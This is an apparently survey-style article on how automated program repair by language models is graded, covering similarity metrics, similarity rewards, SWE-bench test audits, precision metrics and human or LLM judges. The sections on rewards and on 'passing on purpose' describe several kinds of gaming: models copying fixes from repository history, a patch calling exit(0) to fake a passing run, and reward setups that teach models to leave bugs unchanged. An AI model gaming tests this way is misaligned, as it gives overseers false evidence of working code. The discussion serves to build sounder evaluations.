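To test their score, Gruzinov and colleagues collected 26,568 answers from nine models on HumanEvalFix, a set of 984 small buggy programs in six languages. They ran the tests and measured how strongly each score correlated with passing, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. They then added the same 2,000 to 3,000 random characters to the start of the original code, the reference fix and the answer, and recalculated the scores.

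| Score | Correlation with passing | Correlation after adding shared text |
|---|---|---|
| Excision Score, comparing tokens | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Excision Score, comparing lines | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| SARI | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| BLEU | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Edit similarity | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The random characters have nothing to do with the repair, so they shouldn't affect a good score. They lower the correlation for BLEU, CodeBLEU and edit similarity, but not for the Excision Score. Rescaling BLEU so that the lowest score in the dataset becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1 wouldn't help, because it doesn't change the correlation.

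The Excision Score improves on BLEU for the original programs, but only to a limited extent. The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation that a straight-line fit explains, is about 41% for the Excision Score and 26% for BLEU. Even the best similarity score therefore disagrees with the tests on many answers. These correlations are also calculated over single answers, so they don't show how often a score would rank two models correctly.

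The advantage also depends on the size of the edit. The reference changes about 5% of the code in HumanEvalFix and about 21% in CanItEdit, a set of Python editing tasks. Gruzinov and colleagues found no significant difference between the scores on CanItEdit. The Excision Score is therefore most useful for small fixes in long programs, which are typical in repair.

Removing the shared code doesn't solve the problem of equivalent fixes, and can make it worse. In the array example, the reference deletes `<=` and adds `<`. Answer B keeps `<=` and adds `- 1`, so it shares no edits with the reference and gets no credit, though it scored 61.5 on BLEU. Changing the condition to `i > N` would make the function return zero for every non-empty array, but this wrong answer would get some credit because it deletes `<=`, as the reference does.

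### Similarity as a training reward

Similarity scores can also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts the same problem several times and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. Tests could supply the reward instead, but then every attempt needs a working copy of the project to run in. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) says that this requirement had limited earlier work to about 10,000 training tasks. *SWE-RM* (2025) gives another reason to avoid tests as a reward, since a continuous score can separate attempts more finely.

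Exact match is as easy to compute as similarity, but it is a poor reward for repair. Researchers trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on real software issues with each of two rewards. One gave 1 for a patch identical to the developer's and 0 for any other patch. The other gave the textual similarity of the two patches, from 0 to 1. They tested the resulting models on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, and told the models which files to edit.

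| Training | Correctly formatted edits | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| Fine-tuning on example solutions | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| Exact-match reward | 94.2% | 29.0% |
| Similarity reward | 95.6% | 34.8% |

The average exact-match reward was still about zero at the end of training because the model almost never reproduced a developer's patch. But the model improved from 5.4% to 29.0%, probably because it learned to write edits in the right format. The similarity reward added another 5.8 points with almost no difference in formatting, so this gain more likely came from better repairs.

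This is because of how these training methods use the reward. *Nemotron-Cascade* uses GRPO, which compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. If every attempt gets zero, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the problem. With a similarity score, one attempt is nearly always closer to the reference than another, even if all of them are wrong.

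Comparing attempts within a group also removes much of the inflation that makes similarity misleading in a results table. If shared code adds 60 points to every attempt at a problem, subtracting the group's average removes those points, whereas a published average would include them. The reward only has to be higher for better attempts more often than not, and many of its errors cancel out over thousands of problems. It doesn't have to measure how many bugs the model can fix. The researchers can still use tests to measure that in the finished model, as they did in this experiment.

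But some errors don't cancel out, because they are always in the same direction. Suppose a model produces the four functions in the earlier BLEU table and BLEU is the reward. The average score is 65.5, so training would favour the unchanged bug, which scores 93.7, and discourage the correct `while` loop, which scores 58.3. With enough of this training, a model could learn to leave buggy code unchanged.

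Wang, Lee and colleagues prevent this by giving an unchanged program a reward of 0. They give −1 to a patch that the software can't parse. Scoring the unchanged bug as 0 lowers the average for the four functions to 42.1. Both correct fixes then score above the average, while the unchanged bug and the function that works only on the tested arrays score below it.

They also compared two ways of measuring similarity. The lexical version compares the text of the patches. For the other, they asked a language model, Kimi-Dev-72B, whether the patch is semantically similar to the developer's, and used the probability of "yes" as the reward. They trained the same 14-billion-parameter model with each measure, then repeated the training with every reward below 0.5 set to zero. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified issues resolved, averaged over four runs.

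| Reward | Correct files given | Four retrieved files given |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 41.7% | 38.8% |
| Lexical similarity | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| Lexical similarity, low scores set to zero | 42.8% | 41.6% |
| Model-judged similarity | 43.0% | 42.3% |
| Model-judged similarity, low scores set to zero | 42.9% | 42.1% |

Setting low scores to zero helped slightly when similarity was lexical, but not when a model judged it. Wang, Lee and colleagues conclude that lexical scores below 0.5 are unreliable guidance, while the model's scores still separate better patches from worse ones when the text differs a lot from the reference. This is plausible, because a patch that shares little text with the reference may be wrong or may just take another approach, but the evidence is thin. Removing low lexical scores gained only 0.2 and 0.4 points, which is one or two issues out of 500. Even model-judged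 similarity beat lexical similarity by only 0.4 points with the correct files and 1.1 with retrieved ones.

All the rewards improved the model more when it worked from retrieved files, some of which could be irrelevant, than when it received the correct files. Lexical similarity alone added 2.4 points with retrieved files and 0.9 with the correct ones. The model may therefore have learned, in part, to choose the right place to edit. Text similarity rewards this fairly well, since a patch to the wrong file will have little in common with the developer's.

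A lexical reward also favours the developer's way of fixing a bug over other correct ways. The researchers who trained Llama 3.3 acknowledge that this may keep a model from exploring equivalent solutions. Setting low scores to zero doesn't help, because a correct but unusual patch then gets the same reward as a program with the bug left in.

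## Running the repaired program against tests

When a grader runs the repaired program, the wording of the fix no longer matters. Answer E, the correct `while` loop that scores low in text comparisons, passes as the developer's own line would. But the verdict depends on the quality of the tests, and recent audits of the best-known repair benchmarks found tests that accept wrong fixes or reject correct ones.

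### From patch to verdict

In *What's in a Benchmark?*, Martinez and Franch (2026) call SWE-bench the most popular benchmark in program repair. By September 2025, they counted 133 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, which ranks systems by the share of issues they resolve.

Each task has two sets of tests, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the original code and pass once the issue is fixed. The PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the fix, so they catch patches that break something else. The repair system has no access to either set.

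Suppose that the file with the array function also contains a function `largest`, which works and has a test of its own. The grader would then proceed like this:

1. It restores the faulty file and the library versions that the program needs.
2. It applies the model's patch.
3. It compiles the program and rejects the patch if compilation fails.
4. It runs the two tests that failed before, on {1, 2, 3} and {10, 20, 30, 40}, and the test for `largest`, which passed before.
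5. It reads the test log and accepts the patch only if all three tests passed.

Once the grader has extracted the code, answers A, B and E pass. Answer C fails because its loop still reads one element too many. Answer D also passes, although it returns the right totals for almost no arrays other than those two.

All four passing answers are plausible patches, but research groups disagree about whether a plausible patch counts as correct. *Automated Program Repair* (Renzullo, Reiter and colleagues, 2024) compares the definitions of correctness used for published repair systems. For SynFix, a patch is correct if it passes the tests; for VRepair, it must have the same meaning as the original fix; and for VFix, it must meet both conditions.

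The last step can go wrong even if the tests are good. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies of how graders decide whether a patch is correct. One of them, UTBoost, repaired the software that reads SWE-bench's test logs. That repair alone changed the verdict on 64 patches for SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, and on 79 for SWE-bench Verified.

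### More attempts, more lucky passes

When grading relies on tests, pass@k counts plausible patches, meaning those that pass the tests, so a wrong patch that passes counts as much as a correct one.

When tests are weak, a larger k inflates pass@k mainly through bugs that the model can't fix. If a model makes ten attempts at such a bug and one wrong patch passes, pass@1 is 10%. Pass@5 is 50%, because half of the 252 possible sets of five attempts include that patch, and pass@10 is 100%. The true score is zero in all three cases. On an easy bug, with eight correct patches and one wrong patch that passes, pass@1 is 90% instead of 80%, but pass@5 is 100% either way.

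Attempts also accumulate when an agent keeps revising its patch until its own tests pass. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on 449 repair tasks in which models wrote both the patches and the tests, while the researchers held back the benchmark's tests for a final check. At first, 229 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed the generated tests, and 50 of those failed the final check. After revision, 251 passed the generated tests, and 64 of those failed the final check. Revision therefore raised the number of patches that passed the generated tests by 22, but the number that also passed the final check by only 8. For GPT-4o, the increases were 22 and 9.

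Revision still helped a little, but less than half as much as the generated tests alone indicated.

### Wrong fixes that pass

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) gives an example from Django, a Python web framework. The task was to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The password must go in an environment variable, which can hold only text, so the developer's fix converts it to text first. The benchmark's test tries only the password "secret", which is already text. Twenty-five patches that leave out the conversion pass that test but would fail if the password setting were a number.

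Yu and colleagues looked for such gaps in all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. First they had GPT-5 write tests for lines that the developer's fix affects and the existing tests never run. Then they had it write wrong patches that pass every existing test, and new tests to catch them. Three models voted on whether each of these patches behaved differently from the developer's fix.

Of 11,041 patches from the top 30 systems that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the stronger tests. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

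Some of those rejections may be mistakes. Even the Django example is open to dispute, because the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords. They read the new tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 tasks where a test required some detail peculiar to the developer's fix. They corrected those tests before arriving at the figure of 2,184. Dropping the 53 tasks instead gives 1,683, or 15.2%, so the main finding doesn't depend on the corrections. They also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error and found mostly faulty logic (47) and incomplete fixes (35). This is somewhat reassuring, though sorting patches this way assumes that each one contains an error.

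A different audit found a lower share of wrong patches, but left many cases undecided. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined 877 plausible patches from three systems. Running all the developers' tests, not just those the benchmark selects, exposed 68 wrong patches. The researchers then tried to generate inputs on which a patch and the developer's fix behave differently, and succeeded for 260 patches. They read 77 of the 260 and judged 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain.

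Their estimate scales up the 22 wrong patches found in a 30% sample to about 73 among the 260. Adding 23 more that only the developers' tests had caught gives about 96 of 877, or 11.0%. These wrong patches inflated the three systems' scores by an average of 6.4 points. But the estimate treats every uncertain patch as correct. If all of them were wrong, the share of wrong patches would be about 30%. Most of that range comes from issues whose descriptions are too vague about what the program should do, which more tests can't resolve.

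Harder benchmarks don't necessarily have stronger tests. SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks in several programming languages, and they require larger code changes than those in SWE-bench Verified. Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 of its tasks, and scores on those tasks fell by 16.5 points on average, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

### Correct fixes that fail

When a developer writes a test alongside a fix, the test may depend on details of the fix that nobody outside the project could guess. One SWE-bench Verified task is to make a diagram tool in Pylint, a Python code checker, read type hints. The developer's fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports it by name. The issue doesn't mention that name, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test runs.

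OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details of one implementation, such as the function name. In another 18.8%, they checked for features not described in the issue. For instance, a task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one fault in a function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

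The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose, which were ones o3 found difficult. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no system could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks like these that seemed almost impossible. In one, the tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly specify. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of Django. A test that is too strict can therefore favour a model trained on the answer over one that works out a valid fix.

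OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, but later audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. Two groups then reviewed the flagged tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). The faults included tests that were too strict, tests that checked too little, and vague or misleading instructions. Tests that checked too little were the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent-assisted reviewers.

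The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%, or 587 tasks. The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so at least 105 of those passes came from broken ones. About 69 of these could be due to weak tests. The other 36 or more must come from tasks with a different main fault, where the model guessed well, remembered the fix or found it somewhere.

Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag, so the number of broken tasks could be higher. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes one person's audit of the entire benchmark, which found that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable because of ambiguity or narrow tests. That range excludes tasks whose only flaw is weak tests, so it is compatible with OpenAI's result.

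Datacurve, which makes DeepSWE, a rival to SWE-bench Pro, tried to measure how often each benchmark grades individual patches wrongly, which audits of tasks don't show. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times on each task, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. According to those judgments, SWE-bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct patches and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones, compared with 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE. Datacurve has an obvious interest in this result, and the language model can misjudge patches. The 900 attempts per benchmark also cover only 30 tasks, so a few badly tested tasks could shift the rates a good deal.

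DeepSWE's method is still sensible. According to Epoch AI, its tasks are new, and each has a hand-written checking program that tests observable behaviour rather than a particular implementation. For the Pylint task, such a program would run the diagram tool and check its output for the type, whatever the functions inside are called.

Reducing both kinds of error at once is hard. When patches must pass every test, adding tests for the same set of patches can only reduce the number accepted, and each new test risks rejecting a correct patch. The 53 faulty tasks in *SWE-ABS* arose this way, even though Yu and colleagues had a separate step for removing overly specific tests.

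*SWEPatchTest* (2026) measures both errors together. A generated test suite succeeds on a task only if it detects the original bug, accepts every correct patch in a collection and rejects every wrong one. Wu and colleagues report that the best configuration detected the bug on 59.3% of 619 tasks but met all three conditions on only 9.2%. The conditions are hard to meet because a suite fails if it misjudges one patch among many. The labels "correct" and "wrong" come from the original benchmarks' tests, so faults in those tests carry over to the labels.

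### Passing on purpose without fixing anything

A wrong patch usually passes weak tests by accident. Answer D looks more deliberate, since nobody would write `return N == 3 ? 6 : 100;` without knowing which arrays the tests use. SWE-bench prevents this trick by hiding its tests, but agents that can run commands can use other tricks.

A model can pass the tests by looking up the answer. SWE-bench Pro takes its tasks from real projects, and a project's version history may contain the developer's fix. Artificial Analysis removed the benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models had copied fixes from that history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Stronger tests wouldn't catch this, because the copied patch is correct. The benchmark's makers have to put the fix out of the agent's reach. DeepSWE avoids the problem because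 nobody merged fixes for its tasks into the public projects, and its agents work without internet access.

An agent can also interfere with the grading. This risk is older than language models. Wu and colleagues describe a test setup for repairs to the programming language PHP in which the patched PHP helped judge its own tests, so a patch could affect its own grade. In the array example, a patch could make `sum` call `exit(0)`, which ends the program at once and reports success to the operating system. A grader that uses only that report would record a pass, although no test had checked a total. A careful grader keeps a list of the tests it expects, requires a result for each one, and restores the original test files before it runs them.

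### Correct fixes that rewrite everything

Tests ignore how much of the program a fix changes, but two recent metrics take it into account.

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* starts from correct programs and has language models insert bugs, so that the researchers know which lines need changing. Suppose a program has k bugs. For each bug i, the grader takes the model's edits for that bug, combines them with the reference fixes for all the others, and runs the tests. Let passᵢ be 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't. Then

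precision = (pass₁ × |E₁| + … + passₖ × |Eₖ|) / |Ê|

recall = (pass₁ + … + passₖ) / k,

where |Eᵢ| is the number of lines in the reference fix for bug i and |Ê| is the number of lines that the model edited. Recall is the share of bugs fixed, and precision is roughly the share of edited lines that were necessary.

Answer B edits only the one line needed, so its precision is 1. Answer E edits two lines, the loop header and the line below it, so its precision is 1/2. That seems harsh for such a small rewrite. For single-line bugs, the published scores are calculated with an allowance of two extra lines per bug if the model's fix depends on them, which raises answer E's precision to 1. If answer E also renamed `s` to `total` throughout, it would edit four lines. All four would depend on one another, but only three would count, the one needed and the two extra, so its precision would be 3/4.

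The benchmark has 5,751 programs with single-line bugs and 484 with multi-line bugs, some of them in full repositories. The prompts included an instruction to make minimal changes.

| Model | Type of bug | Passes tests | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | single-line | 75.7% | 71.8% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | single-line | 79.0% | 45.0% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | single-line | 76.1% | 39.7% | 71.7% |
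| Gemini 3.1 Pro | longer | 85.1% | 77.8% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | longer | 84.3% | 60.9% | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | longer | 75.8% | 77.8% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | longer | 68.6% | 37.1% | 59.1% |

On the longer bugs, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 are less than a point apart on tests but 17 points apart on precision. Letting models try again after a failure improved their test scores without making their edits more precise. Even Claude Code, an agent that could see the tests and error messages, reached a precision of only about 50%.

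Precision can be low because a model changed too much or because it failed to fix a bug, since an unfixed bug adds nothing to the numerator. Recall misses some fixed bugs. GPT-5.1-Codex passes the tests on 76.1% of the single-line programs but has a recall of 71.7%, which would be impossible if recall counted every fixed bug. When a model rewrites a large part of the program, the grader can't cleanly transplant its edits for one bug into the reference solution, so it doesn't count the fix. Recall therefore partly penalises rewriting too. Precision is better supported, since it had a rank correlation of 0.72 with experienced Python programmers' ratings of how well targeted the patches were.

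Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, build the size limit into pass@k. Their fix_p@k uses the same formula,

fix_p@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

but c counts only those of the n attempts that pass the tests and satisfy

D(X, Y′) / D(X, Y) ≤ p.

Here X is the buggy program, Y is the reference fix, Y′ is the model's fix, and D is the minimum number of lines that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one program into another. Ke and colleagues divide each distance by the length of X, but that cancels out. With p = 1, a fix may change no more lines than the reference does, and with p = 2 it may change up to twice as many.

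In the array example, the reference changes one line. Answer B also changes one line and counts at p = 1, while answer E changes two and counts only when p is at least 2. Answer D passes the tests but fails at both settings, because it replaces the four lines of the body with one, which gives it a distance of 4. Rejecting D is a lucky side effect, since a cheat that changed only one line would still count.

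Ke and colleagues tested older models on 164 Python bugs and 352 bugs in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model in two ways, using a different reward each time. One reward depended only on passing the tests, while the other also favoured small edits once enough of the model's attempts at a bug succeeded.

| Model | Python, pass@1 | Python, fix₁@1 | Verilog, pass@1 | Verilog, fix₁@1 |
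|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.5% | 52.2% | 69.5% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4, told to make minimal changes | 86.9% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 22.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.7% | 44.9% | 56.7% | 19.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Qwen, rewarded for passing tests | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Qwen, also rewarded for small edits | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

Training on tests alone raised Qwen's pass rate on Verilog by 11 points and cut its fix₁@1 by 28. The model had learned to make programs work by rewriting them. With the second reward, it passed slightly more tests, and nearly all its successful Verilog fixes were as small as the reference. At least for this model, keeping edits small didn't reduce correctness.

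Some users won't mind a rewrite, such as someone who just wants a broken thirty-line script to work and may never read the code. A rewrite can also improve the code. In a sample of patches that passed the tests with imperfect precision, 1.9% had lost precision because they fixed real bugs that the reference solution still contained. It is also unfair to mark a model down for ignoring a limit that nobody mentioned. Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 points when the prompt in *Precise Debugging Benchmark* no longer asked for minimal edits, so that model can evidently keep its edits small when told to.

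A size limit matters more when colleagues have to review the changes. It also matters more when the tests are weak, because a rewrite changes working code that the tests may not cover. The simplest solution is to report the pass rate and edit size separately, so that readers can decide how much edit size matters to them.

### When running counts as passing

Some graders run the program without checking its result. Chargeishvili (2026), in *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, shows how misleading that can be. FORM is a symbolic algebra language that particle physicists use to process very long formulas. Chargeishvili trained a small model to write FORM and compared that model with much larger general ones, which were given a syntax guide. The models wrote new programs rather than repairing existing ones, but the grading problem is the same.

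On 100 open-ended tasks, 83.0% of the small model's programs ran without an error. On the 89 tasks where results could be compared, only 18.0% of its programs produced the same result as the reference. For GLM-5.3, a general model with 756 billion parameters, the figures were 65.0% and 5.6%.

FORM subtracts the program's result from the reference result. If the difference simplifies to zero, the two are equal, so different notations for the same expression, such as `b*b` and `b^2`, match. A program may also print extra results without losing the point.

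Even so, the 18.0% underestimates the share of correct programs, because many of the tasks allow more than one answer. One task is to extract the coefficient of "a specific term", but the term isn't named. In another, the reference multiplies the result by a symbol that isn't in the instruction. A program can follow a reasonable reading of the task and still fail. The match rate is therefore a lower bound on correctness, and the share of programs that run is an upper bound, since a program that crashes can't be right. These bounds are very far apart for the small model.

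The bound also favours some models over others. The small model learned from examples produced by the same process as the references, so it may have picked up some of their arbitrary choices.

Vague instructions are only part of the explanation. A second set of 44 tasks comes from a FORM tutorial and has well-defined answers. Three of them print nothing to compare, so the output check covers the other 41.

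| Model | Programs that ran | Programs with the right result |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 24 | 8 |
| The small FORM model | 19 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 14 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 | 5 | 5 |

GLM-5.3 looks far better than GLM-5.2 if running is enough, but the two are practically equal once the result counts.

Bug reports are often as vague as the first set of instructions. If a report says only that the program prints the wrong total, a test that requires one exact line of output can reject correct fixes in the same way.

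### Grading without tests

When nobody has written tests for a program, a grader can still run it and look for behaviour that is wrong in any program, such as a crash or an illegal use of memory. For the array bug, a memory checker would report an error when the loop reads past the end of the array, so it would reject answer C without knowing what the total should be. It would not reject answer D, which never reads the array. Wu and colleagues report that one such tool, Opad, rejected 321 of 427 patches that earlier researchers had labelled wrong. In one case, it also rejected a valid fix because the fix triggered an unrelated fault that was already in the program.

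If a reference fix exists, the grader can run both versions on random inputs and compare the results. A few random arrays would expose answer D. In a study of 638 Java patches that Wu and colleagues describe, this method caught 274 of the 381 patches labelled wrong. It also found differences in 16 of the 257 patches labelled correct. The researchers checked those 16 and found that 10 were wrong and 6 were false alarms, some caused by inputs the program was never meant to handle. Answer E could also cause a false alarm if the numbers were decimals, because it adds up the array from the end, and rounding could make its total differ from the reference in the last digit.

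Without a reference, a language model can write tests from the bug report. These tests are better suited to choosing among several patches than to grading them. In one experiment that used tests generated from issue reports to filter patches, only 47.8% of the patches that got through passed the benchmark's own tests, and the filter rejected four out of five patches that would have passed them. Generating tests by recording the buggy program's current behavior is also risky. For the array function, such a test could record the faulty total as the expected result and would then reject every correct fix.

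## Having people or language models judge the fix

A person can read the code and, without running it, accept answer E, the correct `while` loop, and reject answer D, which works only on the tested arrays. They can also accept a good fix that fails a test over a detail such as a function's name, and reject a patch that just switches off a warning, even though that patch would pass a test that checks only whether the warning appears.

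But readers miss errors that tests would catch. For example, they could easily overlook that answer B fails on an empty array if N is unsigned, which a single test would expose. Researchers therefore often run the tests first and have people read only the patches that pass. This saves work, but readers can then correct only false acceptances.

### Blind reading and agreement

A careful review starts by hiding where each patch came from. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, did this when it asked maintainers of open-source projects to review patches by models and people. According to its paper *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR also deleted leftover debugging files, which the models had not been told to remove.

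The researchers next write a rubric, a list of what a valid fix must do, preferably before anyone sees the patches. At least two people then rate each patch independently. The researchers measure agreement before the raters discuss their differences, because ratings reached by consensus don't show how much the raters disagreed at first.

The percentage of matching verdicts is a poor measure of agreement, because two people tossing coins would match half the time. Fleiss's kappa corrects for this:

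κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

P is the share of rater pairs that give a patch the same label, averaged over all patches. Pₑ is the share expected by chance. If the only labels are "valid" and "invalid", and v is the share of all labels that are "valid", then Pₑ = v² + (1 − v)². Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance.

Suppose three people label ten patches. They are unanimous on six and split two to one on the other four, and 18 of their 30 labels are "valid". A unanimous patch counts as 1 and a split patch as 1/3, since one of its three pairs of labels agrees. The observed agreement P is (6 + 4/3)/10, or 0.73. The agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, is 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52, so kappa is 0.44.

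Kappa can look low when one label dominates, even if raters usually agree. If 90% of the labels were "valid", the agreement expected by chance (Pₑ) would be 0.82, and raters whose verdicts matched 90% of the time would get a kappa of 0.44. It helps to report the percentage of matching verdicts alongside kappa.

### Three readers and 52 patches

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured how well developers agree when they judge patches alone, in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*. They used 52 patches for five bugs at Google, and every patch made the failing test pass. Sanitizers, which watch a running program for faults such as reading uninitialised memory, had reported the bugs. Three of the researchers each read the bug reports and the developers' fixes, wrote a rubric for each bug, and labelled all the patches.

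The raters had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.31. If about half of the labels were "valid", they were unanimous on roughly 25 of the 52 patches, compared with 13 expected by chance. They disagreed about the root cause of a bug, about whether a patch could include unnecessary changes, and about requirements unrelated to what the code does. Sometimes they disagreed because a rater had misunderstood the code.

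Each rater then labelled the patches again with a colleague's rubric. Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond the chance agreement expected from each rater's label frequencies. Kappa was only 0.35 to 0.49 between the same rater's first and second sets of labels. It had been 0.19 to 0.39 between different people using their own rubrics, so changing the rubric changed a person's verdicts almost as much as changing the person did. When two raters used the same rubric, their kappa was 0.53 to 0.84.

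The three raters then discussed their disagreements and wrote one shared rubric per bug. Three new raters labelled the same patches with these rubrics and reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.66. This may slightly overstate the agreement that shared rubrics produce, because the rubrics' writers had already discussed those patches and knew which points needed settling. But the result was similar on a larger set of 115 patches for 48 bugs, where three raters with shared rubrics were unanimous on 81 patches (70%).

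The raters disagreed on 34 patches, but only two of those disagreements were about whether the code worked. In 15 cases a rater had overlooked a requirement in the rubric, in nine the raters disagreed about unnecessary changes, and in eight the rubric was unclear.

Raters can agree closely and still be wrong. One sample rubric covers a bug where a C++ class never initializes a new member. The rubric reasonably requires the right initial value, but it also requires setting that value on the line that declares the member. A patch that set the same value in the class's constructor could behave identically and would still fail. Every rater would agree on that verdict, but the rubric would have brought back some of the strictness about form that human grading was supposed to avoid.

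### Partial credit for finding the bug

A reader can also give marks for part of a repair. Zhang, Pientka and Si (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course*, graded nine models on 150 faulty programs by students learning the language OCaml. There were 50 programs each with syntax errors, type errors and logical errors, and each model tried every program five times. They combined a compiler and automatic tests with grading by hand, on this scale:

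- 4 points for a perfect repair
- 3 for a repair with redundant changes, such as extra helper functions or needless reformatting
- 2 for locating the error but failing to repair it, or introducing a new one
- 1 for neither locating nor repairing the error

Unchanged code scores zero, so Answer C, which quotes the right loop header but leaves the bug in the code, would probably get zero even though it locates the bug correctly. An answer that found the faulty loop condition but changed it to `i < N - 1`, which skips the last element, would get 2.

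The table shows four models' results on syntax errors. The last column gives each model's points as a share of the maximum, calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Perfect repairs | All repairs | Located but not repaired | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 82.4% | 85.6% | 3.2% | 86.8% |
| GPT-4o | 81.2% | 89.6% | 6.4% | 91.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.4% | 83.6% | 14.0% | 89.9% |
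| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.6% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 72.2% |

With partial credit, Claude 3.7 Sonnet earned more points than o3-mini even though it repaired fewer programs. This is because Claude often located an error that it didn't fix, while 9.6% of o3-mini's answers earned nothing. Partial credit also cuts GPT-4o's lead over Qwen from 39.6 points to 19.5.

Zhang and colleagues convert these levels into university grades, which makes the scale even more lenient. A perfect repair scores 8.45, and an answer that neither finds nor fixes the error scores 4.95. Qwen fixes half of the programs in syntax repair and gets a B.

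Partial credit matters much less for logical errors than for syntax errors. Depending on the model, between 1.6% and 11.0% of answers located the logical error without repairing it. Syntax errors are easy to locate because the compiler's message usually points near them. For logical errors, the models received the program and the homework question, but no failing test.

A student may learn a lot from being shown the faulty line, but an automatic repair system can't use a correct diagnosis without a fix.

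### A language model applies the rubric

Reviewing patches by hand is slow, so Shi and colleagues also tried a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as the judge. The model first drafted a rubric for each bug from the bug report and the developer's fix. Two people corrected each rubric, and the model then used it to label patches.

People corrected 44 of the 50 drafts, mostly by deleting text. In 31 drafts they removed needless demands, such as a rule that changes must be minimal, and in ten they removed requirements that only the developer's own fix would meet.

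With the corrected rubrics, the judge matched the human consensus on 78% of the 115 patches, and on 87% of the 81 patches where all three human raters had agreed from the start. The consensus was that 71 of the 115 patches were invalid, so a judge that rejected every patch would have matched it 62% of the time.

The judge mostly erred by accepting invalid patches. It accepted 22 of the 71 invalid patches and rejected 3 of the 44 valid ones. In total it accepted 63 patches, whereas people accepted 44 and all 115 had passed the tests. With this judge, a benchmark's success rate would be 55% instead of 38%. The judge is more useful for filtering out invalid patches, because 49 of the 52 patches it rejected were invalid.

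Shi and colleagues repeated the grading with less help:

| What the judge received | Verdicts matching people | Valid patches accepted | Accepted patches that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected rubric | 78% | 93% | 65% |
| Uncorrected rubric | 70% | 66% | 60% |
| Uncorrected rubric without a set structure | 62% | 82% | 51% |
| Developer's fix, no rubric | 69% | 84% | 56% |

These percentages imply that the judge using the uncorrected rubric accepted about 48 patches, close to the 44 that were valid. But it accepted only about 29 of the valid patches and rejected the other 15. Comparing the judge's overall pass rate with people's would have missed these errors because the false acceptances and false rejections nearly cancelled out, so the check has to compare verdicts patch by patch.

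The judge also rejected five patches for compilation errors, although all five had compiled and passed their test. The rubric required a new dependency that these patches didn't need. A grader can avoid such mistakes by giving the judge the compiler's result and asking it only about what compiling the code can't show.

### Strict and lenient instructions

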